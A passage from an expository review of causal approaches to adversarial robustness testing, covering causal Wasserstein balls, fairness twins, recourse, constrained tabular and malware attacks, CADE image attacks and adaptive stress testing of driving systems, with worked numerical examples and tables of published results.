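The paper's text gives the first two losses as the absolute values |x − y| and |x + y|, which makes more sense. For the plain difference x − y, the worst perturbation shifts everyone by the same amount. The equations allow such a shift, so both balls would have the same worst case if they used the same cost.

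The exact percentages are uncertain because a random sample can miss the worst distribution in either ball, and may miss by more in one than in the other. The figures can't be averages over the whole range of α. Reversing the sign of education turns a model with α into one with −α and (x − y)² into (x + y)². Averages over a symmetric range should therefore be about the same for both losses, but at a radius of 0.4 the table has 29.6% for one and 1.86% for the other. Either the benefit depends strongly on α or the sampling missed the worst distributions by a lot.

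With only two variables, the arrow from age to education already allows everything that order allows, so the G-causal and adapted balls are the same. The experiment therefore measures what the equations add to order, but not what a graph adds. The researchers also did not train a model against either ball. They say that showing practical benefits will take separate work on real applications.

### How much data the equations save

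With many variables, the radius needed under the ordinary distance to cover the sampling error shrinks very slowly as data accumulate. Ehyaei and colleagues avoid this by estimating each noise term's distribution separately and then combining the estimates.

Suppose the data contain two people, one with age 1 and education 0.7 and another with age −1 and education −0.9. With α = 0.5, their values of U_E are 0.2 and −0.4. Swapping these values gives two more people, one with age 1 and education 0.1 and another with age −1 and education −0.3. With N records and n variables, there are up to Nⁿ combinations.

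For the structural distance, if each noise term is a single number, the radius that covers the sampling error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(2p)), however many variables there are. For the ordinary distance with d variables, it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) when d is greater than 2p. With ten variables and p = 1, halving the radius takes four times as much data for the structural distance and 1,024 times as much for the ordinary one.

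The bound assumes that the noise terms are independent, that all values lie within a bounded range and that the equations are known, so it does not cover errors in the equations. A separate theorem applies to a version of the distance that replaces the strict constraint with a penalty. It guarantees that the result converges as the estimated equations approach the true ones, but does not give a rate.

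### Predictions that survive interventions

The earlier example of the noon price, where a tiny difference revealed the evening price, has a counterpart that does not involve time. Visentin and Cheridito (2025), in *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, consider two variables:

X = ε or −ε, with equal probability

Y = 1 if X is positive, −1 if X is negative

The task is to predict Y from X with the smallest squared error. As long as ε is above 0, X determines Y and the best loss is 0. If X is always 0, it gives no information about Y, so the best prediction is 0 and the loss is 1. The ordinary distance between the two distributions is ε, so it shrinks to 0 as ε does, but the optimal loss jumps from 0 to 1. The G-causal distance for the graph X → Y never falls below 1, because the coupling has to change Y by 2 in half of the cases.

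Visentin and Cheridito prove that such jumps cannot occur under the G-causal distance if predictors use only the target's direct causes. The proof also requires a loss that is convex in the prediction and does not change too steeply with the data.

They also prove that the best predictor of this kind is robust to interventions, which are changes to how variables other than the target arise. It has the lowest worst-case loss of any predictor, including those that use every variable, over all distributions in which the target responds to its direct causes as before and those causes stay within their original range of values. Unlike the balls, this set of distributions has no radius, so the interventions can be arbitrarily large.

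For example, a lender wants to estimate how far behind borrowers are with their payments, Y, from their debt, X, and the number of reminder letters they have received, Z:

Y = X + U_Y

Z = Y + U_Z

X and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Predicting Y from debt alone gives an average squared error of 1. Using the letters as well halves the error, because they are a consequence of Y and so carry information about it. If the lender changes its policy and Z rises by 4 for everyone, the predictions that use the letters all rise by 2 and their error rises to 4.5, while the error from debt alone stays at 1. If Z rises by only 1, the predictor that uses the letters still does better, with an error of 0.75.

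The proof is similar. For any predictor that uses variables beyond the target's direct causes, the adversary can make those variables independent of the target and its causes. The extra variables then carry no useful information, so the predictor can't do better than the best one that uses only the direct causes.

In simulations with ten variables, Visentin and Cheridito repeatedly replaced the equation of one variable other than the two targets. The regression that used all the variables did better than the causal regression when these interventions were small, but its worst-case error grew quickly as they became stronger, while the causal regression's error stayed stable. Portfolios of 100 simulated stocks, chosen using 20 market factors, showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that non-causal methods can be nearly optimal when shifts are mild.

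Causal regressions had larger worst-case errors when trained on synthetic data from generators that ignored the graph than when trained on data from a generator that respected it.

None of these interventions changed the targets' own equations. The simulations therefore illustrate the theorem but do not show what happens when its central assumption fails, for example when borrowers with the same debt start missing more payments.

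### Twins and fair treatment

Causal perturbations can also test whether a model treats similar people alike, which researchers call individual fairness. In *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) define similarity through an SCM that includes a sensitive attribute such as race. For each person, they compute a counterfactual twin by changing the sensitive attribute, keeping the other noise terms fixed and recalculating everything the attribute affects.

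Suppose members of group 1 earn 2 more on average than members of group 0, so that income is X = 2S + U, where S is the group. A person in group 0 with an income of 1 has U = 1. Their twin in group 1 has the same U and therefore an income of 3. Changing only the group label would leave the income at 1, which describes someone in group 1 with U = −1, a much lower earner relative to that group.

The distance between twins is zero, so the search set consists of a small ball around the original person and one around each twin. With a radius of 0.5, the set in the example includes people in group 0 with incomes from 0.5 to 1.5 and people in group 1 with incomes from 2.5 to 3.5. *Causal Fair Metric* (2023) describes such a set as a cylinder. Moving along its axis changes the sensitive attribute and its consequences, while moving away from the axis makes small changes to everything else.

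Testers include these twins for a different reason than other perturbations. A model that treats twins differently will also treat real people differently because of the attribute. The perturbation itself cannot occur in deployment, in the sense that no applicant will reappear with a different race.

The team trained classifiers on two real datasets, Adult (census records) and COMPAS (criminal justice records), and on synthetic data. Their method, CAPIFY, adds a penalty for the highest loss at any twin and for abrupt changes in the model's output near the original person. They measured unfairness as the share of people for whom some record within a radius of 0.05 received a different decision:

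| Training method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: unfair share | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: unfair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 21% | 68% | 21% |
| Adversarial, without causal model | 80% | 22% | 68% | 18% |
| Adversarial, on the causal search set | 80% | 23% | 67% | 14% |
| CAPIFY | 78% | 7% | 63% | 6% |

On Adult, direct adversarial training on the right search set did not help, while CAPIFY reduced the unfair share by about two thirds. Almost all of this improvement came from the twins. When the researchers held the sensitive attribute fixed, only 4% to 5% of people could receive a different decision under each of the four methods.

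The loss of accuracy varied widely. On a synthetic dataset with nonlinear equations, CAPIFY lowered accuracy from 71% to 45% and the unfair share from 57% to 38%. The researchers acknowledge that a penalty cannot guarantee a fair classifier. Because the same causal model defined the twins in both training and evaluation, an error in its equations could make an unfair classifier look fair.

### Recommendations with a safety margin

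Algorithmic recourse means recommending changes a person could make to reverse a decision. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021) connects recourse with adversarial perturbations, because a recommendation may fail if the person's circumstances differ slightly from those recorded.

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income and savings add up to at least 10, and savings follow the equation:

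savings = 0.5 × income + U

An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 3 has a total of 7. Raising their income by 2 also raises their savings by 1, which brings the total to exactly 10. Ignoring the effect on savings would lead to a recommended increase of 3.

The smallest sufficient increase in income leaves no margin, so any setback makes it fail. To protect the applicant against a drop of up to 0.4 in each noise term, the lender must allow for a loss of 0.4 in income and 0.6 in savings, because the lower income also reduces savings by 0.2. The total can fall by 1, so the applicant needs to raise their income by 2.67. A lender who treated the two losses as unrelated would allow for a total loss of only 0.8 and recommend an increase of 2.53. In the worst case, the applicant would then have a total of 9.8 and be rejected again.

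### Hidden common causes

All of these methods that use noise terms assume that the terms are independent. A cause that affects two variables but is missing from the data violates this assumption. Suppose unrecorded family wealth affects both education and savings. In an extreme case, the noise terms for education and savings are both 1 for the half of people who come from wealthy families and both −1 for the other half.

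Every distribution in the structural ball has independent noise, so the ball excludes the real distribution at any radius. Recombining the noise terms also creates people who don't exist, with one term at 1 and the other at −1, and they make up half of the recombined population. If a model fails only when both terms are −1, it fails for half of the real people but only a quarter of the recombined ones. Assuming independent noise therefore produces false alarms and makes real failures look rarer than they are.

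Cheridito and Eckstein show how ignoring a common cause can distort an estimated treatment effect. In their example, 90% of wealthy people drink wine and 90% are healthy, while both figures are 10% for everyone else. Within each group, drinking wine and being healthy are unrelated, so comparing people of equal wealth correctly shows that wine has no effect on health. Across the whole population, however, 82% of wine drinkers are healthy compared with 18% of non-drinkers, so an estimate that ignores wealth shows an apparent effect of 0.64.

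If the recorded values for the two levels of wealth are very close together, an adversary in an ordinary ball can erase this information with a very small shift. Under the G-causal distance, the same change is a large shift. The average treatment effect can change at most in proportion to the size of the shift under this distance, provided that the outcome is bounded and people at every level of the recorded causes have some minimum chance of receiving the treatment and of not receiving it. This protects information about a common cause only if the data include that cause.

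### Noise that the record does not reveal

Some equations do not let the tester recover the noise. Suppose a person has a degree if 0.5A + U is above 0, where A is age as before and U is a standard normal variable. If someone with A = 1 has a degree, U could be any number above −0.5. Lowering A to 0 would leave them with a degree only if U is above 0, which has a probability of 72% given that U is above −0.5. No single perturbed record is correct, so the tester can either draw U at random from the possible values or include both outcomes in the search set.

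Even when the noise can be recovered, different equations may fit the data equally well. Let X and U each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other. The equations Y = U and Y = X × U produce the same distribution of X and Y. For a record with X = 1 and Y = 1, changing X to −1 leaves Y at 1 under the first equation and changes it to −1 under the second. Observational data cannot determine which perturbed record is right. Assuming additive noise excludes the second equation, but the data provide no evidence for that assumption.

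The graph doesn't distinguish the two equations either, because both are compatible with an arrow from X to Y. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes that the couplings Cheridito and Eckstein allow are valid counterfactual couplings, meaning that each corresponds to some SCM with the same graph. Using the graph alone therefore keeps several possible answers in the search set, while using the equations commits the tester to one. An experiment that sets X directly would not distinguish the equations, since Y would equal 1 in half of the cases under either. The tester would need to observe the same case under both values of X with its noise unchanged, which is rarely possible with people.

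## Finding attacks that keep records, programs and images valid

Few real datasets come with known structural equations, so testers who attack one record at a time usually start from simpler rules that an expert can write down, such as that a total must equal the sum of its parts. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gathered such rules for five public datasets and used them to test more than 200 models.

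### Rules for records

Some rules prevent the attacker from changing a field, such as the 19 fields in the loan data that the lender controls. Others keep a field between its smallest and largest values in the training data. The rest relate fields to one another. For example, the hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash.

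| Dataset | What the model judges | Features | Rules relating features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | network traffic that may come from a botnet | 756 | 360 |
| LCLD | loan applications | 28 | 9 |
| URL | web addresses that may be phishing | 63 | 14 |
| WiDS | survival of intensive-care patients | 186 | 31 |
| Malware | Windows programs | 24,222 | 7 |

With only seven rules for 24,222 features, many descriptions can satisfy the rules even though no program could match them. The ranges can also wrongly exclude realistic cases, such as an applicant who earns more than anyone in the training data.

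Suppose a loan record lists two debts of 3 and 5 and a total of 8, and a gradient step changes it to (4, 5, 7). An attack program can deal with the mismatch in several ways:

| Method | What the program does | Record afterwards | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | subtracts an amount from the attack's score that grows with the mismatch of 2 | (4, 5, 7), to improve in later steps | the final record may still break the rule |
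| Projection | moves to the nearest record that obeys the rule | (3.33, 4.33, 7.67) | hard to compute for if-then rules |
| Repair | recalculates the total | (4, 5, 9) | may undo the change that fooled the model |
| Search among valid operations | adds 1 to a debt and to the total together | (4, 5, 9) | finds only what the listed operations can produce |

The benchmark's attack, CAA, combines two programs. CAPGD follows the gradient for ten steps, using penalties and projection. MOEVA, the evolutionary search from the hardening study, produces variants over 100 generations and favors those that fool the model, differ little from the original input and break few rules.

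Simonetto and colleagues attack only records of the class that matters most, such as phishing addresses, and only those that the model classifies correctly. If the altered record breaks a rule, they count the attack as a failure. These are some of their results, with the distance from the original record capped at 0.5:

| Dataset | Model design | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training |
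|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| URL | STG | 93.3% | 58.0% | 90.0% |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% | 94.0% |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 75.5% | 45.9% | 65.1% |
| Malware | TabNet | 99.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |

The malware models appear almost immune, but only to changes within the cap. In the hardening study, realistic attacks changed malware files far more than attacks on the files' numerical descriptions did.

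Scores for a single class can also make a model look better than it is. After adversarial training, the TabNet design recognized 91.8% of phishing addresses under attack, more than any other design trained the same way. But its accuracy on all unaltered addresses was only 70%, because it also flagged about 59% of the legitimate ones.

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that attacks that ignore the rules make models look more robust than they are. Such an attack can produce only records that the benchmark then discards, so it can do less measured damage than a more restricted attack. Among ordinarily trained models, accuracy under attacks that ignored the rules had no relation to accuracy under attacks that followed them, so a tester can't use the simpler attack even to rank such models.

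### From numbers back to working programs

A loan record is already a list of numbers, so changing the numbers changes the record. A malware detector, however, extracts numbers from a program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the problem space and the set of their numerical descriptions the feature space. Going from a program to its description is easy, but the reverse is hard. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) gives three reasons: a description does not determine a program, the altered program must still work, and a valid change to the code may alter features that the attacker meant to leave unchanged.

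Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs such an attack to state four constraints:

- **Available transformations:** the changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not deleting it.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the object must still do, checked with a set of tests.
- **Plausibility:** what must look genuine to a person who inspects the object.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** which routine cleaning steps, such as removing unused code, the change must survive.

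They write the altered program's description as:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here z is the program, T is the change to it, and φ turns a program into features. The original features are x, the change the attacker wants to make to them is δ, and the side effects are η. Suppose a detector flags programs that score above 0, and a malicious app scores 2. The attacker adds code with a harmless-looking feature that lowers the score by 3. If that code needs another component that raises the score by 1.5, the app scores 0.5 and the detector still flags it. The same code can have different side effects in another app, so the attacker usually has to make the change and measure the result.

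The paper proves that a problem-space attack can exist only if there is also a feature-space attack that obeys the rules real objects obey. If no permitted list of numbers fools the detector, no real program will either. But a feature-space attack doesn't guarantee a problem-space attack, because there may be no program that matches the numbers. The theorem is useful to a tester only if the search for feature-space attacks is thorough and the feature-space rules admit every real program.

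Their experiment on Android malware shows that a cap on the number of changed features fails that last condition. Using about 170,000 apps, they attacked DREBIN, a detector that sums the weights of the features it finds, and a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly. The hardened version had looked safer in feature-space tests because evading it takes more changed features.

The attack added code from harmless apps and left the malicious behavior intact. It fooled both the ordinary and the hardened detector with every malicious app they had caught before, except those on which the program-analysis software crashed. Evading the hardened detector required changing more features, but the altered apps differed little in size and complexity from those that evaded the ordinary one. Most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. A test with a tight cap on changed features would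 have missed attacks that took only minutes per app to produce.

### LCSA: learning the dependencies from data

Written rules say that a total must match its parts, but they seldom say that savings tend to rise with income. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, try to learn such dependencies. Their Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack (LCSA) assumes that the attacker knows the target model's parameters. It works as follows:

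1. Learn ten SCMs, each from a different random sample of the training records. In each SCM, small neural networks predict every feature from its presumed causes. Training penalizes cycles and unnecessary arrows, and the program keeps only the strongest 10% of possible arrows.
2. Change some features directly and pass each change on to everything downstream, using the average prediction of the ten SCMs.
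3. Take four steps that only increase the target model's loss, then 16 that also penalize records the SCMs find too unlikely.
4. Choose a single category wherever the search has used a mixture, and keep the record only if it fools the model and stays within the limits.

For feature j, the total change is:

δ_j = ν_j + average over the SCMs of [ f_j(changed causes) − f_j(original causes) ]

The attack chooses ν_j directly, and the second term adds the effect of changes in the feature's causes. This is the previous section's procedure of changing noise terms, but with learned equations.

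To measure how unlikely a numerical feature is, LCSA squares the part that its causes do not explain and divides by twice its usual variance. Suppose savings equal 0.5 × income + U, where U has a standard deviation of 0.5. An applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 1.5, and the attack raises the income by 2:

| Record | Income | Savings | U | Violation score for savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
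| Original | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only income changed | 6 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Change passed on | 6 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Passing the change on doesn't lower the likelihood any further, and it can help the search. If the lender's model reacts to savings but not to income, the ordinary gradient with respect to income is zero. LCSA's gradient includes the effect of income on savings, so the search can find attacks that change income to alter the model's output through savings.

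LCSA also caps the distance from the original record, and enforcing this cap can make the features less consistent with each other. With a cap of 1 per feature, the program would cut the income change from 2 to 1 but leave the savings change at 1, although the equation now gives 0.5.

In the main experiments, a record's total violation score could rise by up to the median score of the training records, so a typical record's score could double.

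### The 50 comparisons

Zhou and colleagues used the same five datasets and five model designs as TabularBench and tested each combination with two ways of capping distance, for 50 settings in total. They counted an altered record as a success only if it stayed within both the distance cap and the likelihood limit. The next table shows some of the accuracies under attack. PGD is projected gradient descent adapted to each feature's type and range, while CAPGD also uses the written rules.

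| Dataset | Model design | PGD | CAPGD | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 34.7% | 11.3% | 2.1% |
| LCLD | STG | 63.1% | 56.4% | 46.3% |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1% | 94.9% | 14.5% |
| WiDS | STG | 76.8% | 61.9% | 67.6% |
| Malware | TabNet | 98.7% | 96.5% | 94.1% |

The paper counts 45 wins for LCSA against six other attacks. LCSA produced the lowest accuracy outright in 41 of these, and the other four were ties in which no attack had any effect.

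The scoring favors LCSA, because only LCSA searches for records within the likelihood limit. The comparison also leaves out CAA because it already includes CAA's two parts, CAPGD and MOEVA, separately. But a combined attack succeeds whenever either part does, so it can beat both. Under the same distance cap, TabularBench reports lower model accuracy under CAA than Zhou and colleagues report under LCSA in five of 25 settings, and the same accuracy in two. On CTU traffic, for example, CAA reduced the TabNet model's accuracy to 0%, while LCSA reduced it to 10.6%. The two papers test validity differently, so this comparison is only rough.

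A likely record may still be impossible. Zhou and colleagues checked how many altered records broke at least one written rule before any final correction:

| Dataset | CAPGD | LCSA |
|---|---|---|
| URL | 25.7% | 4.1% |
| LCLD | 48.9% | 22.6% |
| CTU | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| WiDS | 34.6% | 13.1% |
| Malware | 18.7% | 7.5% |

LCSA broke fewer rules, but on CTU more than half of its records described impossible traffic. The likelihood limit does not enforce the written rules, so some of the successes in the main comparison may not be valid attacks.

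LCSA's examples were still useful for training. On URL, adversarial training with them raised the TabTransformer's accuracy from 2.1% to 88.9% under LCSA and from 54.1% to 84.2% under MOEVA. Accuracy on unaltered phishing addresses fell from 93.6% to 91.5%.

### When the learned model is wrong

Real datasets don't reveal their true equations, so the researchers also generated data from equations they had chosen. They could then measure how far each altered record departed from the truth. They called the average departure the structural consistency error:

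| Structure | CAPGD: accuracy | CAPGD: error | LCSA: accuracy | LCSA: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 8.3% | 1.59 | 13.9% | 0.14 |
| Two causes of one effect | 19.5% | 2.28 | 16.2% | 0.11 |
| Common cause | 14.8% | 2.01 | 16.7% | 0.08 |
| Feedback loop | 18.7% | 2.15 | 15.3% | 0.64 |

In the second and fourth rows, LCSA fooled the model more often than CAPGD did, even though LCSA also had a likelihood limit. An unrestricted search with the same distance cap could have found those failures too, but CAPGD did not.

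The error was largest for the feedback loop, because LCSA has to put the features in an order without cycles. That error was still less than a third of CAPGD's.

The researchers then damaged the learned SCMs by adding noise to the equations, deleting arrows or reversing them. With the common cause, the model's accuracy under attack was still only 29.5% after they deleted 40% of the arrows. It stayed below 35% when they reversed arrows. They conclude that the attack doesn't need a perfect SCM.

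That conclusion holds for fooling the model but not for keeping records realistic. Reversing arrows in the SCM raised the consistency error to 9.2, more than four times that of CAPGD, which doesn't use the causal structure. An attack with a wrong SCM can therefore keep finding failures while more and more of those failures are false alarms. On real data, the tester wouldn't notice this from the likelihood limit, because that limit is calculated from the same wrong SCM.

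Learning ten SCMs instead of one mainly protects against errors from random variation in the sampled data. If an unrecorded cause affects two features, or if several sets of equations fit the data equally well, all ten SCMs may contain the same error.

### Changing what an image shows

In photographs, the variables with meaningful causes and effects are things like lighting and objects, not single pixels. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents CADE, an attack that changes such factors and then generates the resulting image. Changing what the model must recognize (the label), or its causes, could change the correct answer, so CADE instead changes the label's effects and the other causes of those effects.

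The earlier example of reminder letters illustrates the difference. Suppose the number of letters, Z, now depends on the lender's strictness, W, as well as on how far behind the borrower is, Y:

Z = Y + W + U_Z

With X for the borrower's debt, as before, the best prediction of Y becomes 0.5X + 0.5Z − 0.5W.

| Change | Effect on the prediction | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|
| The lender sends one extra letter | +0.5 | no |
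| Strictness rises by 1, and so do the letters | 0 | no |
| Strictness rises by 1, but the letters stay the same | −0.5 | yes |

The model's response to the extra letter is an error, because the borrower is no further behind than before. Its response in the last row is reasonable, because if a stricter lender sends no more letters than a more lenient one, the borrower is probably less far behind. An attack that makes the lender stricter without updating the variables this affects would count that response as an error.

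For images, CADE uses one neural network to estimate the factors behind a picture and another to draw the picture again after the change. The researchers tried this on synthetic images of a pendulum, a lamp and a shadow, where the model had to recognize the pendulum's angle. The table shows the success rates of attacks designed against one network, ResNet-50, and of the same images on a second, adversarially trained network, VGG-16:

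| What the attack changes | Success against ResNet-50 | Success against VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, by projected gradient descent | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Angle of the light, and with it the shadow | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| Length of the shadow | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Position of the shadow | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| All three | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The pixel changes worked only on the network they were designed for, while the changes to the scene also fooled the other network. But under the researchers' theory, changing the light and letting the shadow follow should do little harm. They suggest it did harm because the drawing network makes small errors, which cause models trained on perfect images to fail. If so, some of the other successes may have the same cause. Passing unchanged pictures through both networks would show how many failures come from redrawing alone.

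A shadow whose length doesn't match the lamp and pendulum is also hard to produce in reality. When CADE changes an effect directly, it overrides the equation for that effect. A lender can easily send an extra letter, but lengthening a shadow without moving anything would take a second lamp or something similar. The graph doesn't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to ask who or what could make the change.

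The task on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, was to decide whether a person was young. CADE fooled the ResNet-50 model 75.8% of the time, compared with 100% for the pixel attack. Cai and colleagues think the causal graph may have been incomplete. An incomplete graph can also produce false alarms. For example, if a changed hairline makes a person look older, "young" may no longer be the correct answer.

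### Distortions that occur together

Attacks on images usually search for the image that a model handles worst, but a tester may want to know which camera settings or lighting conditions cause failures in ordinary use. The usual test applies blur, noise and other distortions one at a time, but in practice they often occur together. In poor light, for example, a photographer may choose a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects, and a higher sensor sensitivity (ISO), which adds noise.

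Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, estimate the effect of each factor within such combinations. They define the average causal effect of changing a factor V from v to v′ as:

ACE = E[ M given do(V = v′) ] − E[ M given do(V = v) ]

M is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The notation do(V = v) means setting the factor V to v regardless of what normally determines it. The audit estimates the effect of this from pictures taken under ordinary conditions. To find the effect of ISO, it compares pictures with similar lighting but different ISO settings. Otherwise it would attribute failures caused by darkness to the ISO setting.

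To check these estimates, the researchers needed images whose true effects they could calculate. They drew ten random causal graphs, each linking five distortions, and used each graph to distort 50,000 photographs. The table gives the true changes in ResNet-50's accuracy, in percentage points, when a distortion goes from absent to mild:

| Distortion | Alone | Combined with others, in different graphs |
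|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | −10.6 | −7.0, −4.8 and −4.7 |
| Gaussian noise | −16.7 | −5.9 and −4.1 |
| Impulse noise | −29.1 | −7.0 and −12.4 |
| Shot noise | −19.0 | −3.6 and −13.6 |
| Pixelation | −12.8 | −5.3 and −3.9 |

Combinations are not safer just because each corruption has a smaller effect within them. If blur has already made the model misclassify a picture, adding noise can't lower its accuracy on that picture any further. But testing corruptions separately can mislead someone choosing between models. Impulse noise alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20 points more than that of Swin-B, another network. In the second graph that included impulse noise, the difference was 2.5 points.

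The audit's estimates differed from the true effects by less than one percentage point on average. Deleting up to four arrows from the assumed graph increased the average error by less than half a percentage point, and adding arrows made almost no difference. These tests did not remove any factor entirely. For example, if nobody recorded the lighting, the audit could not adjust for it and might wrongly attribute its effect to the ISO setting.

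Drenkow and colleagues relied on simulated distortions because public image collections rarely keep enough information about how each picture was taken. The audit also reports averages, so a rare but disastrous combination may hardly affect the result.

### What the tester has to know

The methods fail in different ways when the tester's knowledge is incomplete or wrong:

| Method | Needed in advance | How false alarms arise | How blind spots arise |
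|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | how fields relate and which can change | a missing rule admits impossible records | a rule has exceptions, or a range comes from old data |
| Changes to real programs | valid operations and tests of behavior | weak tests accept broken programs | attackers use an operation that nobody listed |
| LCSA | training data from which to learn the dependencies | a reversed arrow passes changes the wrong way | the likelihood limit excludes rare but real records |
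| CADE | a causal graph that includes the label, and networks that can redraw images | redrawing adds flaws, or the change alters the correct answer | the graph omits a factor |
| Causality-driven audit | a causal graph and recorded factors for each image | an unrecorded factor makes another look harmful | the data lack a condition, or averaging hides it |

Written rules and learned dependencies can cover some of each other's gaps. LCSA produced impossible traffic on CTU even though experts had already written 360 rules for CTU. Checking those rules during the search would remove such records without excluding any real ones, provided the rules have no exceptions. A learned likelihood limit is riskier as a strict cutoff because it could exclude real applicants whose income no longer fits the rest of their record, such as the one in the earlier example who lost a job.

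## Plausible failures in driving and other sequential tasks

A driving program makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situation it faces next. An adversary that controls other cars, pedestrians or sensor errors can therefore almost always force a crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A rule against physically impossible events would not exclude this swerve, but the tested car could not have avoided the crash. Many testers therefore use probability to decide which failures deserve attention.

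### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The tester supplies a simulator and a disturbance model, p(x_t | s_t), which gives the probability of disturbance x_t in situation s_t. The search problem is:

maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … over all sequences that end in a failure

The search is done by a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect rewards. It receives log p(x_t | s_t) at each step and a fixed bonus at the end if the system failed. If the system didn't fail, the program instead loses d, a measure of how far the system was from failing, such as how far apart two cars were when they passed. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most likely one.

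Here are two ways for a car to crash within three steps:

| Path | Probability of each step | Probability of the path | Sum of logs | Speed of impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An oncoming car swerves at the last moment | 0.9, 0.9, 0.00001 | 0.0000081 | −11.7 | 30 m/s |
| A sensor overestimates the distance to the car ahead three times | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 5 m/s |

A search for the most severe crash chooses the swerve. AST chooses the sensor errors, which are about 120 times as likely.

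The bonus has to be large enough that crashes score higher than uneventful drives. On an uneventful drive where each step has a probability of 0.9 and the cars miss each other by 2 meters, the total reward is −0.3 − 2 = −2.3. Without a bonus, this is higher than the reward for either crash, so the program would learn to avoid failures. With a bonus of 100, the crashes score 88.3 and 93.1.

Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. The software's internal state was hidden, so the search chose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Each disturbance was therefore drawn from the disturbance model, and the team could replay any failure from its seeds. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that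 deep reinforcement learning produced more likely failures than the tree search used for aircraft.

### One failure, the likeliest failure or all of them

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both falsification, the search for any failure, and the estimation of failure probabilities. AST falls between the two because it looks for a single failure but uses probability to choose it.

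The most likely single path may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose the car also crashes when the driver ahead brakes in any of 1,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of 0.00002. Each of these paths is less likely than the sensor errors, but together they are 20 times as likely, with a probability of 0.02. A tester who fixes only the most likely path would leave most of the risk in place.

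To see all the kinds of failure in proportion, the tester needs the distribution of failures:

p(x | failure) is proportional to p(x) if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) argues for estimating this distribution because falsification methods tend to converge on a single kind of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports the same problem with AST, and adds that AST often finds crashes the car could not have avoided. Corso, Du and colleagues changed the reward to include knowledge about driving, and the search found a wider range of failures.

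### A commercial truck

Most early tests used simple driving programs, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut into the truck's lane, and the adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The standard deviation of the errors grew with distance, reaching 2 meters along the road for a vehicle 50 meters ahead.

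They compared random sampling with AST and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a generative model on random error sequences, keeps the 30% of its outputs that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those and repeats. After training each method on 1,000 simulated runs, they obtained these results:

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
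|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

AST found many more collisions, but they were much less likely and followed similar patterns. It often pushed the estimated position to the right before the collision, although only errors to the left helped cause one. AST is meant to find the most likely failure, but the learning program may end up far from it. Its average log-probability ranged from about −1,200 to −7,500 in the tuning runs, depending on the settings.

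DiFS caused nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classified four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, and blamed the planner for the other five. But on average, the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time to collision fell below a warning level 2.24 seconds before impact. A planner that reacted to the drop in time to collision might have prevented some of the four collisions classified as unavoidable.

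An unavoidable collision that could happen on a real road is a valid finding, but it may not reveal anything the developers can fix. Lee and colleagues describe a variant of AST that looks for disturbances under which one system fails and another does not. Any crash found this way was avoidable, because the second system avoided it.

### Scenarios from a learned traffic model

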